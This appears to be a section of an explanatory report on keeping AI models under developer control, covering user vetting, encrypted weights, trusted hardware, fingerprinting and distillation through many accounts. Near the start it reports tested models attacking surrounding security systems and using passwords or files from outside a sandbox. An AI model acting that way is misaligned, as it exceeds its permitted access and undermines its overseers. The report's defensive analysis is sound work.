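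For cybersecurity, the developer has to rely more on the access gate, because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A penetration tester's requests are nearly all about breaking into systems, so a filter strict enough to stop a criminal would make the model useless to the tester. The developer can't tell from the request who is asking, so it has to find out another way.

Neither check helps much if the model itself goes beyond what an honest user asked for. In an OpenAI test, models given a very hard hacking exercise could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Without the normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the test scenarios, and Mythos 5.2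 did so in 3.1%. Such behaviour matters most with vetted users, because they get the most capable models and the fewest refusals. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model, announced in November for approved organisations, to stay within the scope that researchers set. The other main defence is monitoring the agent's actions, which a developer shouldn't relax just because it trusts the customer.

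Developers combine checks on users with checks on outputs so that they can filter answers more or less strictly depending on what they know about the user. OpenAI refuses fewer requests from Red members and more from accounts that look risky. None of these tiers lets users see the model's internal workings, which some safety researchers need to do.

If a service loosens its output filters, it has to vet users more strictly to keep misuse at the same level. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. If the service admits all of them and its filters stop 95%, 50 succeed. Suppose the developer also offers a version for professionals, whose filters stop only half of the attackers who get in. To keep the number of successes at 50, the vetting has to turn away 900 of the 1,000. If it turns away only 700, 150 succeed.

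The developer also has to repeat the calculation for every new model. Infobae reports that the GPT-6.2 models resisted attempts to get round their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's early tests, and that OpenAI adjusted their refusals before release. In another internal test, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited recently disclosed browser flaws to run arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Checks that failed at the same rate as before would therefore have let through more dangerous outputs.

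## Encrypting a model so that each output must be unlocked

A hosted service can check users and outputs only because the model runs on machines the developer controls. Trask wanted the same control over a model running on someone else's machines. He used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce a result that only the holder of a secret key can read.

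### Calculating with numbers nobody can read

Cryptographers call readable data plaintext and encrypted data ciphertext. In the schemes relevant here, anyone can encrypt a number with the public key, but turning ciphertext back into plaintext requires the secret key.

A toy scheme for the digits 0 to 9 shows how a computer can add and multiply ciphertexts. The secret key is 1,009. As the public key, the owner publishes some "encrypted zeros", each a multiple of 1,009 plus a small multiple of 10. Two of them are

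$$57{,}533 = 57 \times 1{,}009 + 20 \qquad\qquad 83{,}757 = 83 \times 1{,}009 + 10$$

Anyone can encrypt a digit by adding it to one of these numbers. For example, 3 could become 57,536 and 2 could become 83,759. The owner decrypts the result by dividing it by 1,009 and taking the last digit of the remainder.

| Plaintext | Ciphertext | Remainder after dividing by 1,009 | Decrypted digit |
|---|---|---|---|
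| 3 | 57,536 | 23 | 3 |
| 2 | 83,759 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 + 2 | 57,536 + 83,759 = 141,295 | 35 | 5 |
| 3 × 2 | 57,536 × 83,759 = 4,819,157,824 | 276 | 6 |

A computer can do all the arithmetic in the second column without the key.

The small multiples of 10 are the noise. Without them, the published numbers would be exact multiples of 1,009, and anyone could find the key by working out their largest common factor. But the noise grows with each calculation, and the multiplication in the last row has raised the remainder to 276. If the computer then multiplies that result by an encrypted 1 whose remainder is 11, the answer should still be 6. But 276 × 11 is 3,036, which is more than the key. Dividing by 1,009 leaves 9, so the owner reads 9 instead of 6, with no sign of an error.

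Real schemes use far larger numbers, so a ciphertext can go through more multiplications before this happens. They can also refresh a ciphertext by bootstrapping, which essentially runs the decryption procedure while the data stays encrypted. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes bootstrapping as computationally demanding but fundamental, because it allows a calculation of any length.

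Anyone with a laptop could break the toy scheme. *Encrypted Machine Learning* (Boddeti) explains that the security of real schemes rests on a set of equations in which the secret key is the unknown. Ordinary algebra solves such equations quickly, but once noise is added and only remainders are kept, nobody knows a fast method, even for a quantum computer. Lauter (2021) notes in *Private AI* that these are lattice problems. A practical version of the lattice attacks that AI helped to find in 2026 could therefore expose encrypted models too.

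### Trask's encrypted network

Lauter dates the first neural-network predictions on encrypted data to 2016. The user encrypted the data, and the network stayed readable. Trask instead encrypted the weights and left the data readable. He thought this would help companies that want to train one model on several parties' private data. For example, a company could send an encrypted network to a hospital, which would train it on patient records without handing them over. The company would then decrypt the network, encrypt it with a new key and send it to the next hospital. Neither hospital could use the network or tell that the other had received it.

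A neural network mostly adds and multiplies, which suits homomorphic encryption. But Trask's network also used the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the encryption can't calculate it directly. He replaced it with the first four terms of a Taylor series, a polynomial that approximates it:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{x}{4} - \frac{x^3}{48} + \frac{x^5}{480}$$

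For $x = 1$, the polynomial gives 0.7313 and the sigmoid 0.7311. For $x = 4$, the polynomial gives 2.3 and the sigmoid 0.98, so the network works only while its internal numbers stay small. Newer systems have the same problem. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) fit each polynomial to the range of values that ordinary texts produce, plus a safety margin.

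Trask's scheme also handled only whole numbers, so he multiplied fractions by 1,000 and divided again afterwards.

He first trained a network on XOR, a standard exercise in which the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. He then trained a network with only eight hidden units to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It processed about two reviews a second and had classified 75.6% correctly when the published log stopped after 1,042 reviews, or 4.3% of the training set. The whole set would have taken about three and a half hours. This running score comes from training rather than a test on separate reviews, but it is well above the 50% expected from guessing. The demonstration proves that a network can learn while its weights stay encrypted, but it is little evidence of whether a large one could do so in a reasonable time.

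Trask chose an encryption scheme from Zhou and Wornell's *Efficient Homomorphic Encryption on Integer Vectors and Its Applications* because it was easier to explain than the alternatives, though he warned that it was possibly less secure. Bogos, Gaspoz and Vaudenay (2016) had already published three attacks on it in *Cryptanalysis of a Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*. One recovers a message sent to several users. Another recovers the secret key, and they implemented this attack to confirm that it works.

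The ideas in Trask's post carry over to stronger schemes, so these attacks don't refute his proposal. But the key-recovery attack is a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the attacker submits specially made ciphertexts, sees what they decrypt to, and works out the key from the results. This matters for any plan to unlock outputs one at a time, because a key holder who decrypts predictions on request may be decrypting the attacker's ciphertexts.

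CKKS, the scheme behind most encrypted language models, needs care for a similar reason. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) point to a known attack that uses decrypted results to recover the key in approximate schemes such as CKKS. Their system avoids this attack because the user, who holds the key, never shows the server a decrypted answer. A developer who held the key and released decrypted answers to the machine's operator would need another defence, such as adding fresh noise to each answer.

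### What the secret key opens

Trask's scheme uses one secret key for both the weights and the predictions, just as 1,009 decrypts both weights and results in the toy scheme. Trask's program used the key during training to decrypt each prediction so that he could watch the network's progress, and he noted that the owner could decrypt the whole network afterwards. The encryption therefore doesn't enforce the rule of releasing only outputs, and the key holder has to choose to follow it. Anyone who persuades, bribes or robs the key holder can get the model.

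An honest key holder could also break the rule by mistake. Ciphertexts all look like random numbers, so the operator of the machine could submit an encrypted weight and call it a prediction. If the key holder checked submissions against a list of the encrypted weights, the operator could add 5 to the weight before submitting it and subtract 5 from the decrypted result. Stealing a model this way would take far fewer requests than the model has weights, because a modern ciphertext holds many numbers. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) uses ciphertexts that hold 32,768 numbers each, so about 244,000 of them would hold all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model.

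The key holder therefore needs proof that a ciphertext came from running the real model on an approved question. Jayashankar and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption doesn't provide this proof by itself. The key holder could check by repeating the calculation, but would then have little need for the other machine. A simpler precaution is to release only a short text from each decryption, which greatly slows the theft.

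Trask also claimed that, from an encrypted AI's perspective, the outside world is encrypted too, but his own network received the film reviews as readable 1s and 0s. Encrypting the reviews with the same key wouldn't have changed what the network could learn from them, because a homomorphic calculation gives the same result as an ordinary one, apart from small errors. The encryption only hides the network's results from people and other computers. To keep a model from learning something, a developer has to keep that information out of its inputs.

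His claim about outputs is much stronger. Neither an encrypted prediction nor an encrypted agent's command has any useful effect until someone decrypts it. In 2010 Paul Christiano had proposed running an untrusted AI under homomorphic encryption and decrypting its answer only if the answer passed an automatic check.

### Separating the two permissions

Splitting the model among several organisations would let them unlock an output without unlocking the weights. In *Private Deep Learning with MPC*, a reply to Trask's post, Dahl (2017) described a method of this kind called secure multi-party computation, in which three parties train and run a network together.

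The simplest form works as follows. Suppose a weight is 7, and the parties keep only the last two digits of every number. The developer picks 36 and 85 at random and chooses 86 as the third share, because the three add up to 207, which ends in 07. Each party gets one share, and even two of them together can't work out the weight. If the input is 3, each party multiplies its own share by 3 and keeps the last two digits, which gives 08, 55 and 58. These add up to 121, which ends in 21, the correct output. The parties have opened an output without putting the weight back together. (Here anyone can divide 21 by 3, but a real output mixes a great many weights.)

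Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder, and the parties have to exchange messages each time. The method also requires that the parties not collude, since they could rebuild the model by pooling their shares. The method is developed enough for experiments with fairly large models. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA, a three-party system, took about five minutes to produce each word or word fragment with a 7-billion-weight model. PUMA also assumes that each party follows the protocol, even if it wants to learn the others' data.

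Alternatively, the developer can encrypt the model as Trask did and split only the secret key, so that, for example, three of five key holders must take part in each decryption. This protects against one dishonest or careless person and is much simpler than splitting the whole calculation. But the three people who decrypt an output could also agree to decrypt the weights.

Functional encryption would separate the permissions more completely. The holder of a master key issues lesser keys, each of which reveals only one chosen result from the encrypted data. A lesser key could reveal a model's answer to one approved question but could not be used to read the weights. People would still have to trust the mathematics behind the scheme and the holder of the master key, who could issue a key that reveals everything.

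Cryptographers have workable schemes for simple results, such as weighted sums, but a language model is far more complicated. The general versions are closely related to indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can tell it from any other scrambled program that does the same job. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of obfuscation would be enough, in principle, to build a model that needs its owner's permission for every use. However, no known version of the obfuscation is anywhere near fast enough for a large model.

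Trusted hardware is the method closest to ordinary use. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. The developer encrypts the weights so that only the sealed part can decrypt them. The chip sends the developer a signed statement identifying the program it is running, so the developer can tell whether anyone has altered the program's permission checks. For each request, the program verifies the permission, runs the model and releases only the answer.

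The calculation inside the trusted hardware runs on ordinary decrypted numbers, so the slowdown is modest. In 2024 Cheng and colleagues thought the method was ready for standard processors but not for large models, because no commercial version existed for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Nvidia's newer GPUs have a sealed mode, which weakens that objection. The developer still has to trust the manufacturer's design and signing keys. Someone with the chip in a laboratory can also measure its timing, power use or memory traffic, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from sealed chips in these ways. Trusted hardware therefore protects the weights better against a careless data centre than against a government that wants them.

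### What encrypted inference costs

A language model first processes the whole prompt, then produces the answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time.

Encrypted inference, which means running a trained model on encrypted data, has become much faster in the past two years. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, in 24.6 seconds on one GPU, compared with 602 seconds reported for an earlier system. The measurements for text-generating models vary widely, partly because they cover different stages. The table also includes *ROSETTA* (2026), which combines two encryption schemes. Llama-3-8B has 8 billion weights, and GPT-2 small has just over 0.1 billion.

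| Source | Model | Hardware | Time to process the prompt | Time per new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Several GPUs | 43 s | – |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 GPU | 366 s | – |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 GPU | 94.5 s | – |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight H100 GPUs | 25.3 s | – |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One A100 GPU | – | 97 s |
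| *ROSETTA* | GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B | GPU | – | 78 to 408 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | One H100 GPU | 4,630 s | 544 s |

The prompts for Llama-3-8B in the rows from Fan and You were only 128 tokens long, about a paragraph.

At Yu and colleagues' speed, a 1,000-token answer, or roughly 750 words, would take

$$1{,}000 \times 96.6 \text{ s} = 96{,}600 \text{ s} \approx 27 \text{ hours}$$

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for the GPU, the answer would cost about $54. Without encryption, the model's weights take up 16 billion bytes, and the same GPU can read about 2 trillion bytes of memory a second, so generation takes at least 8 milliseconds per token, or 8 seconds for the whole answer. The encrypted version is up to about 12,000 times slower. That is close to Boddeti's figure of 10,000 and within the range of 1,000 to 100,000 that Cheng and colleagues give.

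The 27 hours is probably optimistic. It is extrapolated to the model's 32 layers from Yu and colleagues' timings of the parts of one layer, which came to 3.02 seconds. Kanpak and Unat ran the whole process on the much smaller GPT-2 and needed 544 seconds per token. For Llama-3-8B they project 0.44 hours per token for bootstrapping alone, so a 1,000-token answer would take at least 18 days. Much of the difference may come from software. One bootstrap took them 368 milliseconds, while You and colleagues report 19 milliseconds on the same type of GPU, though with different settings.

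*Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) reports a far higher speed, 1.61 seconds per token, for a method built around LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights to a model. That speed was measured with 1,000 tokens processed together. A model writing an answer has to finish each token before starting the next, so the figure isn't comparable with those in the table.

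Kanpak and Unat's slower system has an advantage for a developer who wants to review outputs. With most earlier systems, the key holder has to decrypt the result for each token, choose the token, encrypt it and send it back. The key holder would have to do this 1,000 times to see the whole of a 1,000-token answer. Kanpak and Unat's server chooses each token without decrypting it, so the key holder receives one complete encrypted answer. Leaving the choice to the key holder would have saved only 2.2% of the server's time per token.

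All the systems in the table encrypt the user's prompt and leave the weights readable to the server, the opposite of what Trask wanted. Fan and colleagues state that they don't protect the weights. *FHEON* (2025), which presents a toolkit for smaller networks, describes readable weights as typical and mentions encrypting them as a possible extension.

Encrypting the weights would take more computation. Even if the input were readable, the first layer's output would be encrypted, so each later layer would have to multiply encrypted weights by encrypted data. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that multiplying two ciphertexts takes substantially more computation than the other basic operations. Memory would also be a problem. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that encrypted inference with Llama-3-8B needs 112 terabytes, about 7,000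 times the size of the ordinary weights. They cut this more than a hundredfold by using regular patterns in how the system stores readable weights. Encrypted weights look random, so that saving would probably disappear.

Even if the method ran a hundred times faster, a 1,000-token answer would take 16 minutes, on a model far smaller than the ones that raise the most serious safety concerns. For now the method suits small models with short outputs, such as a single score or a yes-or-no answer. A developer that can run the model on its own machines should usually do so without encryption, because it can then check each output at ordinary speed. Encryption is worth using only if the model has to run on machines the developer doesn't trust, or if the developer fears that someone will steal the weights from its own machines.

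### Models that need permission for each use

Some companies want to distribute a model but still be able to charge for or refuse each use. The simplest way is to add a check that runs the model only if the user presents a permission signed by the owner. But someone who has the whole file can find and delete the check, leaving the original model.

Cheng and colleagues call their solution OML, for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Several of them work for the Sentient Foundation, which promotes the idea. OML is meant to build the check so deeply into the model that removing it would be as hard as training the model again. Cheng and colleagues describe several ways to do this. One is essentially Trask's scheme, in which the weights are encrypted and the owner decrypts an output only if the user had permission for that input. They judge it too slow for large language models. Another uses trusted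 hardware. A third scrambles the software, which adds almost no computation but has no proven security against a determined attacker. An owner can also combine these methods, for instance by sealing a small essential part of the model in trusted hardware and scrambling the rest.

*Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) presents OML 1.0 as the version that is ready for use. In this version, the owner doesn't lock the model but fine-tunes it to give particular answers to secret questions, known as fingerprints. A company that wants to host the model signs an agreement and puts down a deposit. The host must then send every user's query to a central platform and get a signed permission for it. Inspectors pose as ordinary users and ask the secret questions. If the host's service gives the secret answer and the platform has no record of a permission, the host loses its deposit.

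If a host runs a share $\alpha$ of its queries without permission and inspectors ask $n$ secret questions, the chance of catching it is $1 - (1-\alpha)^n$. With 50 questions, inspectors would catch a host that runs 10% of its queries without permission 99.5% of the time, but one that does so for 1% only about 40% of the time. Further training also erases some fingerprints, though at least about half survived ordinary fine-tuning in Cheng and colleagues' tests. If only 25 of the 50 still worked, the chance of catching the 10% host would fall to about 93%. A host that deliberately tried to remove the fingerprints might erase more.

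These odds may be good enough for collecting fees, because a company that cheats regularly will probably lose more than it gains. They are much less useful for preventing dangerous outputs. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security", since the inspectors discover a violation only after the model has answered. A single hidden request for help with a weapon could be enough to cause harm, and the risk of losing a deposit won't deter someone who is planning an attack. The inspectors also can't test someone who runs the file privately and never answers outside questions.

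## Counting what many outputs give away together

Requiring permission for each use and filtering each answer both control outputs one at a time, so neither limits what someone can learn by combining many outputs. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a secret formula that multiplies income (in thousands) by one number and years in the job by another, then adds the results. An applicant with an income of 10 and two years in the job scores 40, which fits infinitely many pairs of numbers. A second applicant, with an income of 20 and two years in the job, scores 70. Only 3 and 5 fit both scores, so two outputs that are harmless separately are enough to work out the whole model.

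Nobody can work out a language model's billions of weights from its answers this way, but someone who wants the model's abilities doesn't need its exact weights.

### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a collector sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the replies. The collector then trains another model, the student, to make those replies likely. If $S_i$ is one of $n$ questions and $T_i$ is the teacher's reply to it, the training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce

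$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_\theta(T_i \mid S_i)$$

If the student gives the teacher's next word fragment a probability of 10%, that fragment adds 2.3 to the sum, while at 80% it adds 0.22. After enough training, the student tends to answer as the teacher would, even on similar questions that were not in the set.

To measure how much ability the student has gained, a tester gives the student and the teacher new questions. If the student scored 30% before training and 60% after it, and the teacher scores 80%, the student has closed 30 points of the 50-point gap. The tester should also train a second copy of the student on other material, because extra training of any kind may raise the score.

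Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a rival's model without permission. The distilled model's owner can publish its weights, so hosted access to the original can lead to somebody else releasing an open-weight model trained on its outputs, which shortens the open-weight lag.

A user can divide a harmful task into requests that each look innocuous, and outputs that have passed a filter can still teach another model a harmful skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning, which the distilled model can apply to any subject, but gives no scores.

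### The accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of secretly distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
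| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; marking answers, so that the marks could serve as rewards in training; inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
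| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools | Request data, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. Anthropic noticed the pattern across accounts before it could tell much from any single request. DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic's sample prompt is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which thousands of honest customers might also make. The request became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

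None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Babu also got no immediate answer for *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*.

Moonshot did respond to later claims about its Kimi K3 model. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that on 21 July, after public speculation, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with companies, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited original changes to its architecture. The next day Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), another Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, points out that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 followed on 15 July. But Fable was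 also briefly available in June, before the US government ordered it offline, and a company can add distilled examples late in training. The short gap makes heavy reliance on Fable less likely but doesn't rule out some use.

China's government has rejected the American claims. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that the claims are groundless and that distillation is a common practice, which American companies also apply to Chinese models. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, an earlier ministry statement made both arguments. They are compatible, but calling distillation a common practice defends it without giving evidence that it didn't happen.

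Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attribution, because it rests on network addresses, payment details and request data that the company holds. Just Security cites a similar account about DeepSeek that OpenAI gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives, but OpenAI is also a competitor. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the general accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies. It lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions.

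Even if the attribution is right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the accused companies' models improved. The best outside evidence is about K3. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers. That suggests K3's training data included Claude's text, though some of that text could have come from public web pages or bought datasets. 李 reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release, conceded that distillation could not explain K3's performance.

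### Why a limit on each account did not limit the total

Dividing 16 million exchanges by 24,000 accounts gives about 670 per account. If $N$ is the number of accounts and $q$ the most that each may receive, the total can reach

$$T = N \times q$$

The developer sets $q$, but the collector can increase $N$. With a lifetime limit of 1,000 exchanges per account, the February accounts could have collected 24 million, 50% more than they did. A limit of 100 would have held them to 2.4 million, but the resellers could have reached the original total by expanding to 160,000 accounts. That limit would also have cut off every honest customer after 100 exchanges.

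The same calculation works for Anthropic's later accusations. The legal-affairs site Lawfare reports the figures for Alibaba's April-to-June campaign, and the figures in the other rows come from Anthropic.

| Alleged campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, customer requests passed on to Claude | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
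| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | 860 |

Six, 13 or even 26 exchanges a day is ordinary use for a programmer. A daily limit of 200 would have slowed Alibaba on its busiest day but had little effect on the average account in the other rows. Some accounts are very active despite the low averages, and the limit would still restrict those.

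### From 350 million answers to a thousand

A file of weights is so large that copying it through a chat window looks hopeless. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up

$$\frac{2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 4}{8} = 1.4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}$$

or 1.4 terabytes. A long answer of 4 kilobytes holds about 700 words, so the weights contain as much data as 350 million such answers. At that length, the 16 million exchanges of February come to 64 gigabytes, less than 5% of a file the size of K3.

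This comparison greatly overstates the protection. The file holds everything the model learned, but someone collecting its outputs may want only one ability. The student model trained on those outputs has also already learned a great deal, so the outputs only have to supply what it lacks.

Two studies from 2025 show how few answers can be enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 difficult, varied and well-written questions from a set of 59,000 that were mostly in mathematics. They then trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on these questions, using reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a similar Qwen model on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with its own R1. Both teams tested the trained models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

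| Training examples | Source | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | *s1* | 26.7% |
| 1,000 picked at random | *s1* | 36.7% |
| 1,000 picked with care | *s1* | 50.0% |
| All 59,000 | *s1* | 53.3% |
| About 800,000 | *DeepSeek-R1* | 72.6% |

The 1,000 carefully chosen examples did almost as well as the full 59,000, falling short by one problem out of 30. Even at 20 kilobytes each, the 1,000 examples would fill 20 megabytes, one 70,000th of the size of K3's weights. The DeepSeek row is only roughly comparable because the starting model and scoring method differed slightly.

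A thousand answers may not be enough to transfer other abilities. Qwen had already learned a lot of mathematics, and the examples probably taught it to use that knowledge in longer and more careful reasoning. A model with no background in a subject would need far more. Mathematics also has clear right answers, which makes good examples easy to pick. Still, DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the February total, were 150 times as many as *s1* used.

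Individual outputs vary just as widely in value. DeepMind's 216 million AlphaMissense predictions far outnumber any of these collections, but each is a single score. One worked solution can contain a method that the student applies to thousands of other problems.

### Defences and what they cost

A developer can give a group of related accounts a **shared quota**, so that a collector gains nothing by opening another account. But a university, or a company that builds Claude into a product for thousands of customers, may look like one very large user. It would quickly use up its quota unless the developer granted it an exception, and a collector could try to get the same exception.

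**Linking accounts.** Shared quotas work only if the developer knows which accounts belong together. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one, since resellers replace banned accounts quickly. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba allegedly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic can also require the holders of suspicious accounts to prove their identity. To link accounts, the developer has to keep and compare information about everyone's payments, networks and habits, and it will sometimes link strangers who share a network. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, but an eager new customer may do that too.

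Linking has to extend across companies. Anthropic says Z.AI gave up trying to distil Fable's cyber abilities and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. The Insider reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing data on copying attempts in April 2026. Each exchange exposes more customers' information to a competitor.

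**Hiding reasoning traces.** A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its answer. It makes good training material because it shows another model how to reach the result. Claude now gives users a summary, and Anthropic encrypts the full trace. Honest users therefore lose a way to find out where an answer went wrong. The protection is incomplete, since Anthropic reports that several companies recovered full traces anyway. A collector can also train a model on the final answers.

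**Altering outputs.** The agencies advise developers to change their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful as training data. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards with the same aim that don't affect legitimate customers. That will be hard if the developer can't tell the two groups apart. Suppose 5,000 of a service's million accounts belong to collectors, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 4,500 collectors and 4,975 honest customers. If the alterations make answers worse, more than half of the people who get bad code or advice are honest customers who don't know that anything is wrong. Refusing them openly would at least let them complain. The agencies also say that collectors use sophisticated quality tests to detect altered answers.

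**Limits on data leaving the servers.** The size comparison is more useful against an intruder who wants to steal the weights. A service that sends 10 million answers of 4 kilobytes a day sends 40 gigabytes. If the developer caps all outgoing traffic at 50 gigabytes a day, a thief who hides copied weights in the spare 10 would need 140 days to remove a 1.4-terabyte file. The developer has to set the cap much higher if the service also produces images or video, and it needs a separate, closely guarded route for moving weights between its own data centres. The cap does nothing against distillation, because the answers leave as normal traffic and 150,000 of them take up only 0.6 gigabytes.

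Restricting access avoids some of these costs. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

### A worked release budget

A release budget limits the total output that one person or organisation can collect across all their accounts. To set it, a developer can distil its own model before a collector does. In an invented example, the model is good at finding software flaws, and the developer decides that a freely available model scoring 40% on its security test would be dangerous. The developer then trains a public model on increasing numbers of well-chosen security answers from its own model.

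| Answers used in training | Student's score on the security test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 26% |
| 40,000 | 34% |
| 160,000 | 47% |

The largest set that kept the student below 40% had 40,000 answers. A collector might choose better questions than the developer did, so the developer halves that number and sets the budget at 20,000 units.

A security answer counts as 1 unit, or 5 if it includes the full reasoning trace. Any other answer still counts as 0.05 units, because general reasoning can transfer to security work. The developer should check these weightings by experiment.

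The developer keeps one count for each group of accounts it has linked by payment, network, timing or similar requests. If it discovers that two groups are connected, it adds their totals.

The count runs from the model's launch and never resets, because a collector can keep old answers. A monthly budget of 20,000 answers would allow 240,000 in a year. The total also carries over to the next version, since a student model can learn from the answers of both. The developer can drop the budget once the weights of a comparable model are public.

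At 10,000 units, the service hides reasoning traces from the group and asks for proof of identity, and an employee examines the group's requests. At 20,000, the service automatically stops answering the group's security questions until someone reviews the case. The stop has to be automatic because a collector working at Alibaba's alleged peak rate, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, would receive 20,000 answers in about ten minutes.

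Suppose a collector uses 400 accounts. Each receives 5 security answers and 40 others a day, all without reasoning traces, which adds up to 7 units. No account would reach a limit of 50 units a day. Together the accounts use 2,800 units a day, so they reach the warning level on the fourth day and the stop on the eighth.

The result depends heavily on how many accounts the developer manages to link. If it links only 100 of the 400, it counts 700 units a day and stops that group on the 29th day. By then the collector has about 80,000 units, enough to bring the student to roughly 40%. If $B$ is the budget and $c$ the share of the collector's accounts that the developer links, the collector's total when the stop comes is

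$$\frac{B}{c} = \frac{20{,}000}{0.25} = 80{,}000$$

A developer that expects to link a quarter of a collector's accounts would have to set the budget at 5,000 units to keep the true total at 20,000. Honest users would then reach the limit sooner. A security firm whose 30 analysts each receive ten answers a day would use 20,000 units in 67 days, but 5,000 in 17. The developer can give such a firm a larger budget after checking who it is and what it does with the answers.

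A budget can also fail when someone collects the answers given to separate users. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. If 50,000 unvetted users each receive one security answer a day, the service gives out 20,000 in under ten hours. A reseller that logs enough of those conversations can assemble a training set without any group reaching its limit. The developer can't keep the total below a dangerous level by counting answers. It would have to limit the ability to users it has vetted, or accept that other companies' models may learn it.

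## Deciding who controls access, and what is lost

A developer that keeps a model's weights private decides who may use the model and what they can see. That prevents some misuse, but researchers, defenders and ordinary customers lose something, and one company gains a good deal of power over them. A more generous hosted service can make up for some of the losses.

### What outside researchers need

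In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published studies and interviewed people in the field to find out what access safety researchers need. They sorted access into five kinds: getting answers from the model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internal numbers, changing those numbers, and having background information such as the training data.

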